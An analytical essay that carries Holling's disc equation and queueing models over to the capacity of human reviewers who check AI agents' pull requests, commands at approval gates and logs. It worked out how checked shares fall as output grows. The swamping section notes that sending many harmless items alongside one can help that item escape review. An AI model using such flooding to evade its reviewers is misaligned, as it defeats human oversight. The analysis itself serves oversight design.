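# Holling's disc equation as a model of how much AI output human reviewers can check

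## Holling's experiment and the human review of AI output

Holling's disc equation is a formula from ecology that gives how many prey one predator catches as prey become more plentiful. The catch rises with the supply of prey, but by less and less, because a predator busy with one animal cannot look for another. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling published the equation in 1959. Its name comes from an experiment in which sandpaper discs stood in for the prey. Ecologists still rely on the equation, and Lundberg (2012), in *the disc equation*, calls it a backbone of foraging theory.

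People who check the output of AI systems seem to be in a similar position. Software that writes code, runs commands or makes decisions can produce more in a day than the people answerable for it can read, and reading any of it takes time. As Holling did with shrews, we can ask how the amount reviewers get through changes as the supply grows, and how much goes unexamined.

### From cocoons to discs

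Holling started work in 1952 at a government forest laboratory in Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, where much of the work concerned insects that kill trees. Behind this practical problem was the scientific question of what limits animal numbers. *The Components of Predation as Revealed by a Study of Small-Mammal Predation* (Holling, 1959) opens with an old calculation by Huxley that ten generations from a single aphid would outweigh the population of China if every descendant survived. Ecologists disagreed about what prevents this. Holling took one candidate, predation, and tried to break it into parts.

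Holling studied predation on the European pine sawfly, an insect that small mammals eat while it is in its cocoon. The only predators that mattered were two species of shrew and the deer mouse. Holling's 1957 thesis on the same work, *The components of predation as revealed by a study of predation*, explains that the setting was attractive because it was simple. Only the density of the prey and the density of the predators affected how many cocoons the animals ate. A class blog's summary of the 1959 paper, *The Components of Predation as Revealed by a Study of Small-Mammal Predation* (2015), describes the method. Researchers had sprayed pine plantations with an insect virus at different strengths, which left some plots with many cocoons and others with few, and the marks on an opened cocoon showed which species had eaten it. Holling (2017) recalls in *Bubbles and Spirals* that, in the laboratory,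 shrews dug for sawfly pupae in a sand-floored enclosure while a camera recorded the holes.

Holling separated two ways predators can respond when prey become more common. The functional response is any change in the number of prey each predator eats, and the numerical response is any change in the number of predators in the area. For all three mammals, the functional response was S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Holling combined the two responses to get the percentage of cocoons eaten, which rose with cocoon density up to a point and then fell.

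The functional response looked important enough to study by itself, so later in 1959 Holling set out to explain its characteristics, without using animals, in *Some Characteristics of Simple Types of Predation and Parasitism*. *The paradox of Vito Volterra's predator-prey model* (Ginoux, 2018) reprints his description of the experiment. Holling pinned sandpaper discs, four centimetres across, to a table three feet square. A blindfolded assistant (Holling's secretary, according to Lundberg) stood in front of the table and searched for them by tapping with a finger for one minute. Whenever she found a disc, she set it aside and went on tapping. Holling ran the trial eight times at each density, with four to 256 discs on the table.

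The number of discs she collected rose with the number on the table, but at a steadily decreasing rate. With few discs out, she spent most of the minute tapping and rarely had anything to pick up. With many, she hit a disc almost at once and spent most of the minute removing discs and putting them aside, which took about as long per disc as before. Adding more discs then raised her count only slightly, because it could shorten only the tapping. Ecologists call the time that each catch uses up the handling time. *Type II Functional Response*, a NIMBioS teaching page, includes in it the time spent pursuing, killing and eating the prey, and the time a predator needs before it is ready to search again.

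Ginoux remarks that Holling took his response curves from an artificial situation rather than nature. That is fair for the curve from the table, but not for the S-shaped one, which came from real animals in plantations. Shrews and mice ate disproportionately few cocoons when cocoons were scarce, whereas the assistant's count rose fastest when discs were scarce. She had been told what to look for and had nothing else to do. Teachers still run the experiment. Pulley, Rodriguez and colleagues tried a version on classes in 2019 and described it in *Guiding Students to Understand Functional Responses* (2020).

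### Three shapes of response

Holling's classification has three basic types, and each implies something different about the risk that any single prey animal runs.

- **Type I** rises in a straight line, sometimes up to a limit where it abruptly goes flat. Along the straight part the predator takes the same share of the prey however many there are.
- **Type II** is the curve from the table. It bends from the start and flattens towards a ceiling, so the share taken falls with every increase in prey.
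- **Type III** is the S-shape of the shrews and mice. The share taken climbs at first, while the predator is getting better at finding or using the prey, and falls later, when handling time takes over.

No consumer can have a type I response that never flattens, because handling always takes some time. *Empirical evidence of type III functional responses and why it remains rare* (Kalinkat, Rall and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and asks why type III is so seldom reported. Earlier reviews found it in less than roughly 15% of published cases, and Kalinkat and colleagues found 107 studies reporting it over about two decades. Holling attributed the S-shaped type III curve to learning, which he expected of vertebrates. Later work added other causes. Prey can hide when there are few of them, and a predator may search less hard when searching yields little.

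Type II is the natural curve to try first for reviewers because it is the most common type in the ecological literature and assumes only that attention spent on one thing is not available for another. It may still be the wrong curve. Ecologists have devised dozens of variants, including dome-shaped ones in which the catch eventually drops as prey become very dense, and a reviewer facing an impossible backlog might well check less as it grows.

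### What people are asked to check

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced or done and decides whether it is acceptable. Much of AI governance depends on this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, and the US standards institute NIST, in its risk management framework, asks organisations to define how their human oversight works. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, points out that such rules presuppose that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve, however much there is.

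Three cases will recur. The first is the pull request, a proposed change to a body of code. An AI coding agent, which carries out tasks by itself, writes the change. A developer then reads it, may comment on it, and approves or rejects it before it becomes part of the product.

People also review commands that an agent asks permission to run, such as deleting a folder or sending data to an outside server. Many agent frameworks have what *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes as an approval gate, software that classifies each proposed action, lets the harmless ones through and holds the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them. The reviewer sees a line or two of text instead of several files, and the agent may sit idle until the reviewer answers.

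The last is the log, a record of what an agent has already done. Somebody reads it afterwards, and work continues without waiting for that review. If the agent deleted the wrong folder on Tuesday, a reader on Thursday is too late to stop the deletion but can restore the folder from a backup and change the agent's permissions.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* notes that AI coding agents are moving from suggesting code to executing it. Reviewers therefore have actions to judge as well as text. Suppose a team's agents raised its output of code tenfold, and the same developers had to review it in the same number of hours. To read all of the code, they would have to read each line in a tenth of the time they used to take, whether the extra code came in more pull requests or longer ones.

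### Carrying the terms across

The correspondence between the table and the review queue runs as follows.

| In ecology | In the review of AI output |
|---|---|
| Prey | Item: one unit of AI output that someone could check |
| Predator | Reviewer |
| Eating | Checking |
| Prey density | Volume: items produced per reviewer per working day |
| Attack rate | Pick-up share: the share of passing items that a reviewer with nothing else to do would take up |
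| Handling time | Handling time: reviewer time that one check takes, including getting ready for the next |
| Prey eaten per predator | Checks: items one reviewer checks per day |
| Share of prey eaten | Checked share: checks divided by volume |
| Plateau of the curve | Ceiling: the most items one reviewer can check per day, however many there are |

Most of the rows are straightforward, but the attack rate is not. Holling's assistant had to find discs by touch, and her attack rate measures how quickly she searched the area of the table. Developers don't have to search for pull requests, because they arrive in a list. For reviewers, the attack rate instead reflects whether a free reviewer takes up an arriving item, which depends more on habit, instructions and notifications than on skill in finding things. Prey density also changes meaning, from the number of discs on a table to the number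 of items arriving in a day.

Handling time applies well to human review, but on its own it gives only an upper limit. In a laboratory experiment recounted by NIMBioS, Wiedenmann and O'Neil put predatory stinkbugs with bean beetle larvae and estimated from the fitted curve that one bug could attack at most about 15.5 larvae a day. In the field, the bugs attacked about two a day, even where beetles were abundant. Reviewers also have other demands on their time, such as meetings, so they will probably check less than a limit based on handling time alone would suggest.

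Two differences between Holling's predators and human reviewers are more fundamental. First, reviewers do not live on what they check. Where cocoons were plentiful, deer mice and one of the shrew species became more numerous, and the additional animals ate part of the extra supply. The number of reviewers grows only if an employer decides to hire. Second, hunger and fullness, which Holling spent years working into his models of predation, have no obvious counterpart in reviewers, although boredom and fatigue may have some of the same effects.

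The other difference is that an item can still be bad after it has been checked. A shrew removes a sawfly by eating it, and the assistant removes a disc by putting it aside, but a reviewer can read and approve a pull request and miss the error in it. The number of checks is therefore not the number of errors caught. It is clear when a finger has touched sandpaper, but reviewers may not even agree on what an error is. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement among people who labeled 125 agent actions by risk, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

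### The state of the evidence for the comparison

In *A Journey of Discovery*, an essay on his career, Holling (2006) wrote that the simplified models seemed to apply to everything from bacteria feeding to submarines hunting ships. The same curve describes how fast enzymes process the molecules they act on, a formula that Michaelis and Menten found in 1913. Researchers have also applied the disc equation to people seeking information. These examples make it plausible that the equation fits reviewers, but they don't show that it does.

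As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted the disc equation to people overseeing AI, so applying it to them is an analogy that has not been directly tested. The closest work also assumes limited capacity but does not use the equation's curve. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle, given that their capacity grows slowly and producing more output is easy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and lists how it sets in: reviewers trust the system too readily, tire of repeated requests, and may in time lose the skill to judge the work.

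*Oversight Has a Capacity* comes closest to a measurement, but its result seems to conflict with a simple type II curve. It opens by comparing a gate that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 96 minutes for each action in the first case and less than one minute in the second. The busier gate has the worse outcome, and the paper reports that safety is greatest when the gate sends people fewer than all of the actions it could. In the disc equation, extra items never reduce the number of checks. The result and the equation can both be right if an overloaded reviewer checks at least as many items as before but each check becomes less effective. A direct test would need to vary the number of items as Holling varied the discs, count the checks, and plant known errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

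## The disc equation and the share of output it says can be checked

Holling's blindfolded assistant was always either tapping or putting a disc aside. Likewise, a reviewer is always either free to take up an item or checking one. The disc equation follows from this division of time and two quantities, the handling time h and the pick-up share a.

### From a time budget to a formula

Suppose a reviewer checks f items a day and each check takes a fraction h of the day. Checking then takes up hf of the day and leaves 1 − hf free. A reviewer who makes 12 checks a day, each taking 1/24 of the day, is free for half of it.

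Meanwhile N items a day come past. If they arrive at irregular times, whether or not the reviewer is busy, then about N(1 − hf) of them arrive while the reviewer is free. The reviewer takes up a share a of these and lets the rest go. Every item the reviewer takes up counts as a check, so

f = aN(1 − hf)

The number of checks appears on both sides because each check uses time in which the reviewer could have started another. Multiplying out the bracket gives f = aN − ahNf. Moving the last term to the left gives f(1 + ahN) = aN, and one division then produces the disc equation:

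f = aN / (1 + ahN)

Ecologists derive the equation by the same steps. In the derivation that *Global analysis of a predator-prey model with variable predator search rate* (2019) reviews, a predator that catches M prey in a time T has T − Mh left for searching, and its catch is proportional to that time and to the density of prey. DeLong and Vasseur (2011), in *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude*, present the formula as the straight line aN corrected for the time spent on handling. In their account, a determines what proportion of the possible encounters between consumer and resource end in consumption. This is close to the pick-up share, except that a reviewer's a cannot exceed 1, because nobody can pick up more items than arrive.

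Dividing the checks by the volume gives the checked share:

S = f/N = a / (1 + ahN)

The first equation also gives S = a(1 − hf), which means the reviewer checks an item if it arrives while they are free and they then choose to look at it.

When N is very large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the number of checks approaches aN/(ahN) = 1/h, the ceiling. The checked share approaches 1/(hN), so doubling the volume halves it. Neither limit depends on the pick-up share, a, because it cancels out.

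The half-saturation volume, 1/(ah), lies between the two extremes. At this volume, the reviewer makes half as many checks as the ceiling allows, and the checked share is a/2. Above it, the number of checks rises slowly. Reaching 90% of the ceiling takes nine times the half-saturation volume, and 99% takes ninety-nine times. Aranbarri, Flores and colleagues (2025) show in *Habitat Complexity Reduces the Feeding Strength of Freshwater Predators* that the equation works just as well with the ceiling and the half-saturation volume in place of a and h.

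### A reviewer with a ceiling of 24

If a check takes 15 minutes and the reviewer has six hours a day for checking, then h is 1/24 of the review day and the ceiling is 24 checks a day. The first three columns of the table assume that all the day's items arrive during those six hours and that the reviewer, when free, takes up every item that arrives, so a = 1. The fourth column shows the checked share if the reviewer takes up only half of those items, and the fifth shows it if each check instead takes half as long.

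| Volume per day | Checks per day | Checked share | Share if a = 0.5 | Share if h = 7.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 80% | 44% | 89% |
| 24 | 12 | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 96 | 19.2 | 20% | 17% | 33% |
| 960 | 23.4 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

In the top row, a willing reviewer with six hours misses some of the six items, even though checking them all would take only an hour and a half. This happens because, in this model, an item that turns up during a check does not wait. The reviewer would get to all six if they arrived exactly an hour apart or sat in an inbox. For the same reason, half the items go unchecked at 24 a day, which is exactly the ceiling.

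In the lower rows of the table, extra volume adds very little checking. Going from 96 items a day to 960 adds about four checks and leaves about 860 more items unchecked. One more item raises the expected number of checks by 0.04 at 96 items a day, but by only 0.0006 at 960.

The last two columns show when each parameter matters. At six items a day, halving the pick-up share lowers the checked share by 36 percentage points, while halving the handling time raises it by only nine. At 960 items, halving the pick-up share makes almost no difference, because a reviewer who ignores one item soon meets another, but halving the handling time nearly doubles the checked share. In general, a 1% rise in a raises the checked share by roughly 1% multiplied by the fraction of the day the reviewer is free, and a 1% cut in h raises it by roughly 1% multiplied by the fraction the reviewer is busy. Reminders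 and better notifications therefore help most when reviewers have slack, and would help little when there is far more output than they can check.

Animals can differ in one parameter and not the other. Pritchard, Paterson and colleagues compare two species of freshwater shrimp-like amphipods feeding on fly larvae in *FRAIR*, a guide to software for fitting these curves. The species had nearly the same attack rate, 1.48 and 1.42, but the first needed 0.14 days to handle a larva and the second 0.23. They would eat about the same number of larvae where larvae are scarce, but where larvae are plentiful, the first could eat at most about seven a day and the second a little over four.

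### Safety in numbers for the single item

The checked share is also each item's chance of being checked, and it falls with every additional item that arrives. Ecologists call this effect predator swamping or satiation. In *Responses of an Aphidophagous Ladybird Beetle, Anegleis Cardoni, to Varying Densities*, fourth-stage ladybird larvae ate all the aphids when given 10, half when given 40, 19% when given 160 and 11% when given 320. The drop from 19% to 11% is not far from the halving that the equation predicts when a high volume doubles.

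Swamping also occurs in the wild among periodical cicadas, which spend years underground and then emerge together in enormous numbers. Birds drop the wings of the cicadas they eat, so *Increased Reproductive Success at High Densities and Predator Satiation For Periodical Cicadas* uses the wings on the ground as a rough count of the dead. Birds ate no more cicadas at sites that had more of them, so each cicada there had a better chance of escaping. The number of birds was unrelated to the number of cicadas, so extra birds did not offset this advantage.

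Some prey seem to adjust their defences to the protection they get from being in a group. Tollrian, Duggen and colleagues (2015), in *Density-dependent adjustment of inducible defenses*, studied six systems in which prey, ranging from protozoa to crustaceans, build up defences when predators are around. In all six, the prey defended themselves more when there were more predators and less when there were more of their own kind. This is indirect evidence that crowding lowers the risk to each animal.

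Adding harmless items makes reviewers less likely to check any given harmful one. *Characterizing juvenile salmon predation risk during early marine residence* applies the disc equation to seabirds that eat young salmon among other fish. The study assumes that a bird is as likely to take a salmon as any other fish. It calculates the total catch from the density of all the fish and then assigns salmon a share equal to their proportion of the fish, so a salmon is safer when there are more fish of any kind around it.

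If three of the 96 items in the example are faulty and nothing marks them out, the reviewer checks 0.6 of them a day on average. If the volume rises to 960 and only three are still faulty, the reviewer checks a faulty item about once every 14 working days. If the faulty items also increase tenfold, to 30 a day, the reviewer checks slightly more of them, 0.7 a day, but 29 a day go through unchecked, up from two or three. Anyone who wanted a particular item to escape review could make that more likely by sending many harmless items with it.

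The number of checks also depends on when items arrive, which a daily total doesn't show. *The anti-predator role of within-nest emergence synchrony in sea turtle hatchlings* found that hatchlings leaving the nest in larger groups were at less risk, at least early in the evening, when the crabs that hunt them were most abundant and unlikely to be already handling a catch. In the example, 24 items spread over the day get 12 checks, but if all 24 arrived in the same minute and none waited, only one would be checked.

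### What the equation takes for granted

These results all depend on five premises, each of which is open to doubt in at least some cases of human review.

1. Handling time is constant. Measurements on wintering Bewick's swans, in *The Influence of Food Density, Flock Size, and Disturbance*, contradict this mildly. The birds took about a second and a half per food item, somewhat less where food was dense and somewhat more where people or other things disturbed them, although both correlations were weak. *Interactions between different predator–prey states* models predators that abandon a carcass sooner when fresh prey is plentiful. In that model the ceiling disappears, and the catch goes on rising with the supply. Reviewers who skim when the list is long would also exceed 1/h, at some cost in what they notice.

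2. The reviewer handles one item at a time. A praying mantis can take up to 96 hours to digest a meal that it caught in a tenth of a second, and *Allometry of Ingestion Among Habitat Mimicking Praying Mantises* points out that many species can catch something else while digesting. Only the time that shuts out other prey should then count towards h. Similarly, a developer may start the tests on one pull request and read another while they run. The first pull request may be open for two hours and use twenty minutes of the reviewer's time.

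3. An item that arrives while the reviewer is busy never gets a check. This is reasonable for actions that an agent carries out without asking and that nobody goes back to. It is plainly false for pull requests, which wait in a list.

4. Reviewers do not learn. Someone who has read fifty changes to the same program will probably read the next one faster. Learning, Holling's explanation for the S-shaped curve, can bend the curve upwards at low densities, where the gain from experience can outweigh the time lost to handling. *Revisiting the influence of learning in predator functional response* argues that it can lead to other shapes as well.

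5. The volume does not react to the reviewing. In practice a reviewer may ask for changes and receive a new version, which is another item. Suppose half of all checks end that way in the example. An original volume of 24 then becomes nearly 31, and the checked share falls from 50% to 44%. The effect can go in the other direction when an agent has to stop and wait for an answer, since it produces less in the meantime.

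Review records could show whether human reviewers follow the disc equation's curve. Ecologists commonly test for the curve by regressing the share of prey eaten on the number available, to see whether the share falls from the start as prey numbers rise. *Stage-Dependent Predation by Scymnus (Scymnus) folchinii Against Myzus persicae* applies this test to a ladybird. *Functional Responses of Three Insect Predators to Plutella xylostella Across Developmental Stages* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses it only as a first step, because the result can change with the range of prey densities and the sample size.

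Another reason for caution with reviewers is that their checked share can fall for reasons unrelated to handling time. A developer who does exactly two reviews after lunch, however much has come in, checks a smaller share as volume grows. To distinguish this developer from one who is at the ceiling, someone would have to record how the reviewer spent the day as well as how many checks they completed.

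### When the stock runs down

The disc equation also assumes that checking does not use up the supply of unchecked output. This is reasonable for a steady stream of new output but wrong for a fixed stock, such as last week's log. It was not quite right for Holling's table either, because his assistant set aside the discs she found. Aranbarri and colleagues had the same problem in the laboratory, where their predators depleted the prey during a 24-hour trial. They used the standard remedy, the random predator equation, which Rogers popularised in 1972.

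The reasoning is again short. Let a stock of N₀ items be there at the start and let E be the number the reviewer checks in a time T. The reviewer is free for T − hE. Because the supply is now a number of items and no longer a flow, the pick-up share gives way to a rate, b, at which a free reviewer comes upon any particular item. The chance that an item is still unchecked at the end is e^(−b(T − hE)), so

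E = N₀(1 − e^(−b(T − hE)))

For P reviewers working on the same stock, the exponent becomes −b(PT − hE), as in the version given by *Parameter redundancy in Type III functional response models with consumer interference* (2018). The unknown E again stands on both sides, but this time ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. One can find it by trial and error or with the Lambert W function, which undoes the operation of multiplying a number by its own exponential. Bolker (2012), in *Rogers random predator equation*, derives the solution for one predator:

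E = N₀ − W(bhN₀e^(−b(T − hN₀))) / (bh)

For example, suppose a log has six entries and a reader has one review day, with the same 15 minutes per check. When free, the reader would come upon any given entry twice a day on average. Without the correction, the disc equation gives eight checks, two more than there are entries, while Rogers's equation gives 4.8. With 24 entries, they give 16 and 13.8. The results get closer as the log gets longer, because one day's reading then removes only a small part of it.

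The correction assumes that the reader searches at random. Someone who starts at the top of the log and works down would finish six entries in ninety minutes, so Rogers's equation suits cases where the hard part is finding the relevant entries.

Leaving the correction out can also distort estimates of a and h. Bolker fitted both equations to one set of feeding data. The uncorrected equation gave an attack rate of 0.037 an hour and a handling time of 1.37 hours, while Rogers's equation gave 0.061 an hour and 1.56 hours. Over 24 hours, those handling times imply ceilings of 17.6 and 15.4. Bolker was not completely sure of having scaled the comparison correctly. But the two curves fitted the data almost equally well, so the quality of the fit would not have shown that the uncorrected ceiling was too high. Someone who estimates handling time from how reviewers clear a backlog could make the same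 mistake.

### Fifteen prey in the laboratory and two in the field

Treating the ceiling as a forecast can cause a much larger error. The stinkbugs mentioned earlier are a good example because researchers measured the same predator and prey in several settings, so they could look for the causes of the gap. The laboratory ceiling of 15.5 attacks a day is 14 hours of daylight divided by a fitted handling time of 0.90 hours, both reported by NIMBioS.

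Part of the gap is extrapolation. No bug seems to have reached 15.5 even in the laboratory, as one would expect when the curve climbs so slowly towards its limit. *Searching strategy of the generalist predator Podisus maculiventris*, Wiedenmann's doctoral thesis, reports a maximum of about nine a day at the highest density tried. *A Simulation Model of Podisus maculiventris* (O'Neil, Nagarajan and colleagues, 1996) puts the laboratory figure at about 20 in two days.

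Handling explains little of the rest of the gap, since two attacks at 0.90 hours each take up less than two hours of a 14-hour day. Much of the time goes to resting. In *Searching behavior and time budgets of the predator Podisus maculiventris*, Wiedenmann and O'Neil (1991) watched females on 30 lima bean plants for four hours at a stretch. The bugs spent about an hour on each larva they caught and rested for longer than they searched. Those that rested more attacked less, but time spent searching had no measurable relation to attacks. Resting may save energy, which would help an animal that often has to live where prey is scarce.

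The attack rate was not constant either. *Searching strategy of the predator Podisus maculiventris* (Wiedenmann and O'Neil, 1992) reports that in field cages in soybeans, the area a bug searched shrank as prey became denser, from an estimated half a square metre to about a twentieth of one. At ordinary densities, this kept the bugs at roughly one attack every two days, however many larvae there were. Once the area stopped shrinking, attacks rose with density. *Impact of Prey Density and Facultative Plant Feeding on the Life History* (Wiedenmann, Legaspi and O'Neil, 1996) describes that rise as linear, up to two attacks a day at the greatest densities. Over the range of densities that mattered to farmers, the field curve therefore differed from the laboratory curve in shape as well as height.

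Changing the setting can also matter a good deal within a laboratory. When Aranbarri and colleagues put plastic plants into beakers of predators and prey, consumption fell by more than half in some treatments. Liu and colleagues, whose insects hunted in dishes and small containers, warn that their results do not directly measure predation in the field.

A company could easily repeat the stinkbug calculation with its reviewers, but it would probably overestimate how much they can check. If it timed some reviews, got an average of 15 minutes and divided six hours by that, it would conclude that each reviewer can check 24 items a day. But the timing probably ends at the approval and leaves out the minutes it takes to get ready for the next item. Developers who know that someone is timing them may also work without a break. And they may not have six hours a day for review. If meetings and their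 own programming leave 90 minutes, each reviewer can check at most six items, and at 96 items a day the checked share cannot be much above 6%, compared with 20% in the example.

If reviewers fell short of their computed ceiling by the same factor as the stinkbugs, nearly eight, they would complete three checks instead of 24. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor in people, and it could well be smaller, since employers can ask reviewers to spend more time on review. But a team that wants to know its ceiling would do better to count the checks its reviewers complete on days when they have far more to check than they can manage, because that count already reflects the time taken by meetings and pauses.

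## Output that passes by, output that waits and output held for approval

The disc equation predicts that a reviewer who can do at most 24 checks a day will do only 12 when 24 items arrive, because it treats every item that arrives during a check as lost. Whether that is right depends on how the team has set up its review. Output can pass by the reviewer, it can wait in a list, or the agent can stop until someone approves its next action. Each arrangement needs its own formula, and the same reviewer can appear far behind under one and able to keep up under another.

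### Output that passes by

The disc equation fits someone who watches an agent work on a screen. While they puzzle over one command, the agent runs the next few, and nobody goes back to check those.

Telephone engineers met the same problem a century ago. A caller who finds every line engaged gives up, and the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out what share of calls an exchange loses in this way. If N calls a day arrive at random at a single line and each lasts h on average, the line is in use for a share hN/(1 + hN) of the time. Callers ring without knowing whether the line is free, so the same share of them find it engaged, and the remaining 1/(1 + hN) get through. This equals the share of items checked in the disc equation when a = 1. If a reviewer takes up only a share a of the items, aN replaces N as the number of calls, which gives the full disc equation.

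Zukerman (2013), in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models*, treats the single line as a special case of Erlang's model for any number of lines. He stresses that the share of lost calls in this model depends on the average length of a call but not on how much the lengths vary, a property called insensitivity. This relaxes the disc equation's premise that every check takes the same time. If checks average 15 minutes whatever the volume, the checked share is the same whether they all take 15 minutes or some take two minutes and others an hour.

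Radiation counters follow the formula too. After registering a particle, a detector needs a short "dead time" before it can register another. If N particles arrive per second and the dead time is h, the detector registers N/(1 + hN) of them. In some detectors, a particle that arrives during the dead time restarts it. The count is then Ne^(−hN), which peaks when N reaches 1/h and then falls. A reviewer who had to start again whenever a new item arrived would complete about nine checks a day if 24 items arrived daily, and fewer than two if 96 did. Few reviewers can be that easy to interrupt, but such restarts are one way to get a dome-shaped curve.

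Ecologists have also derived the disc equation from the timing of single catches. Billiard, Bansaye and Chazottes (2017), in *Rejuvenating Functional Responses with Renewal Theory*, start from the fact that the average number of catches per day is one divided by the average time between catches. For a reviewer, this time has two parts. The wait for an item that the reviewer takes up averages 1/(aN) of a day, and the check takes h, so

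f = 1 / (1/(aN) + h)

Multiplying top and bottom by aN gives the disc equation again. This derivation also predicts how much the count should vary from day to day. If T is the time between checks, the variance of the daily count is roughly the variance of T divided by the cube of its mean. If every check takes exactly 15 minutes, the reviewer in the example would make 12 checks a day at a volume of 24 items, with a standard deviation of 1.7. At 96 items a day, the reviewer would make 19.2 checks with a standard deviation of 0.9, because there would be little irregular waiting between checks. If an overloaded reviewer's count varies much more than that, either the checks differ in length or something other than checking is taking up the day.

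Billiard and colleagues tried this kind of inference on grey partridges pecking at seeds. Using the scatter in the data as well as the average, they found evidence that the birds sometimes paused to look around, with a probability of about 0.12. When they ignored the information in the scatter, the simpler model without pauses ranked higher. They warn that differences between individual birds could have produced the same scatter, and differences between reviewers could do the same in a team's data. Their paper also shows that the geometry of searching in two or three dimensions can make a predator's curve flatten even with no handling time, which is another reason not to infer handling time from a flattening curve.

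Coding agents already write far faster than anyone monitoring them live can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. An average adult reads about 5.3 tokens a second, so someone watching a single agent write could read between 11% and 16% of the text, even without stopping to think about it.

### Output that waits

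Pull requests stay in a list until somebody deals with them. The reviewer is then never idle while there is something to check, and the checked share is

S = min(1, 1/(hN))

The reviewer checks everything when output is at or below the ceiling, and 1/h items a day when output is above it. This assumes that the reviewer intends to check every item eventually. If they deliberately skip some items, the 1 inside the bracket becomes a.

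The cost is delay. In the simplest queue, items arrive at random, and handling times vary too, with many short checks and a few long ones. An item then waits on average

h × hN / (1 − hN)

before its check begins. The product hN is the utilisation, the share of the review day that the reviewer spends checking. With 15-minute checks, the average wait is 15 minutes at 50% utilisation, an hour at 80% and 285 minutes at 95%. In the example, 95% means 22.8 items a day, and the wait is most of a six-hour review day. Delay climbs so steeply because a reviewer cannot save up idle time for later. Items come in bunches, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has few quiet spells in which to clear one. Variation in handling time also matters here, although it made no difference to the share of lost calls. If every check took exactly 15 minutes, the waits would be half as long.

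When items arrive at exactly the reviewer's ceiling of 24 a day, the average wait keeps growing. The share checked approaches 100%, but an inbox that started empty would hold about 55 items after 100 working days and keep growing slowly. At 96 items a day, the backlog grows by 72 a day and reaches 1,440 after 20 working days. If the reviewer always takes the oldest item first, an item submitted at that point waits 60 working days. If the reviewer takes the newest first, they check some new items promptly but never reach many older ones. In both cases, the long-run share checked is 25%.

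Most real inboxes probably fall between losing every item that arrives while the reviewer is busy and keeping every item until it is checked. For example, a pull request may go stale, or its author may stop waiting for the reviewer and merge it. A simple model lets only a few items wait and counts any item that arrives when the list is full as unchecked. The table uses the same 15-minute checks and six-hour day.

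| Volume per day | No item can wait (disc equation) | One can wait | Four can wait | Any number can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 24 | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100%, with unbounded delay |
| 96 | 20% | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| 960 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The disc equation is most misleading when output is close to the most a reviewer can check. There it puts the checked share at half of what a queue achieves if items wait until they are checked. Even a very short waiting list removes much of that error. At six items a day, room for one waiting item cuts the unchecked share from 20% to 5%. At 960 items a day the columns barely differ, because the reviewer always has something to do even if nothing waits. A team therefore has to know which arrangement it is in if it is near its ceiling, but can use either formula if it produces many times what it can check.

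### The capacity condition

*Flow-by-Flow* states the limit for a whole institution. Substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that each one needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. For one reviewer and one review day, this is simply hN ≤ 1. When the condition fails, the paper's "coverage ratio", C/(VL), equals the queue's checked share. The paper is careful to add that a ratio below one can also mean that reviewers look at everything less thoroughly.

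The load is a product, so it depends on L as well as V, and L is easy to forget when output grows. A patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification counts as one submission, and so does one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Similarly, an agent that bundles its changes into fewer but larger pull requests lowers V but may leave the load unchanged.

When output passes by, meeting the condition is not enough, as the 80% in the first row of the table shows. In a queue with irregular arrivals, V × L has to stay some way below C to keep the delay tolerable.

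*Flow-by-Flow* then considers how long an institution can stay within the limit. If the load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. With the load growing at 30% a year and no other growth in capacity, doubling capacity postpones this by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. If the load doubled every year, doubling the number of reviewers would postpone it by exactly one year. These figures follow from compound growth and are not forecasts, and the paper describes the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

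The paper proposes limiting the load that enters review by making heavy or frequent submitters give some of their own time for each extra submission. It proves that a cap on reviewers' hours protects them from overload but does not by itself stop the backlog from growing. If demand keeps compounding, the institution can keep the backlog bounded only by admitting a shrinking share of what people want to submit, which leaves much of the work waiting outside review.

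All of this assumes that submitters can keep sending in output regardless of how fast reviewers check it, which an agent cannot do if it has to stop and wait for the reviewer's answer.

### Output held for approval

An agent at an approval gate can have only one request outstanding, so there can never be more waiting requests than agents. A person decides on every action the gate holds, so 100% of those actions are checked, but their volume falls to match the reviewers' pace.

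Suppose an agent runs for a time u between requests and each approval takes h. Every agent then needs the reviewer for a fraction h/(u + h) of its cycle, so one person can serve at most

(u + h)/h = 1 + u/h

agents. With u = 45 minutes and h = 5 minutes, the limit is ten, of which nine are running at any moment and one is under review.

Ten agents would reach this limit only if their requests were evenly spaced. If running times and approval times vary at random, as in the simplest queueing model, the averages are as follows.

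| Agents | Running | Under review | Waiting | Average wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 50 minutes |

Increasing the number of agents from ten to twenty adds only one and a half running agents. The number running levels off towards nine, much as the number of discs Holling's assistant handled in a minute levelled off towards a maximum.

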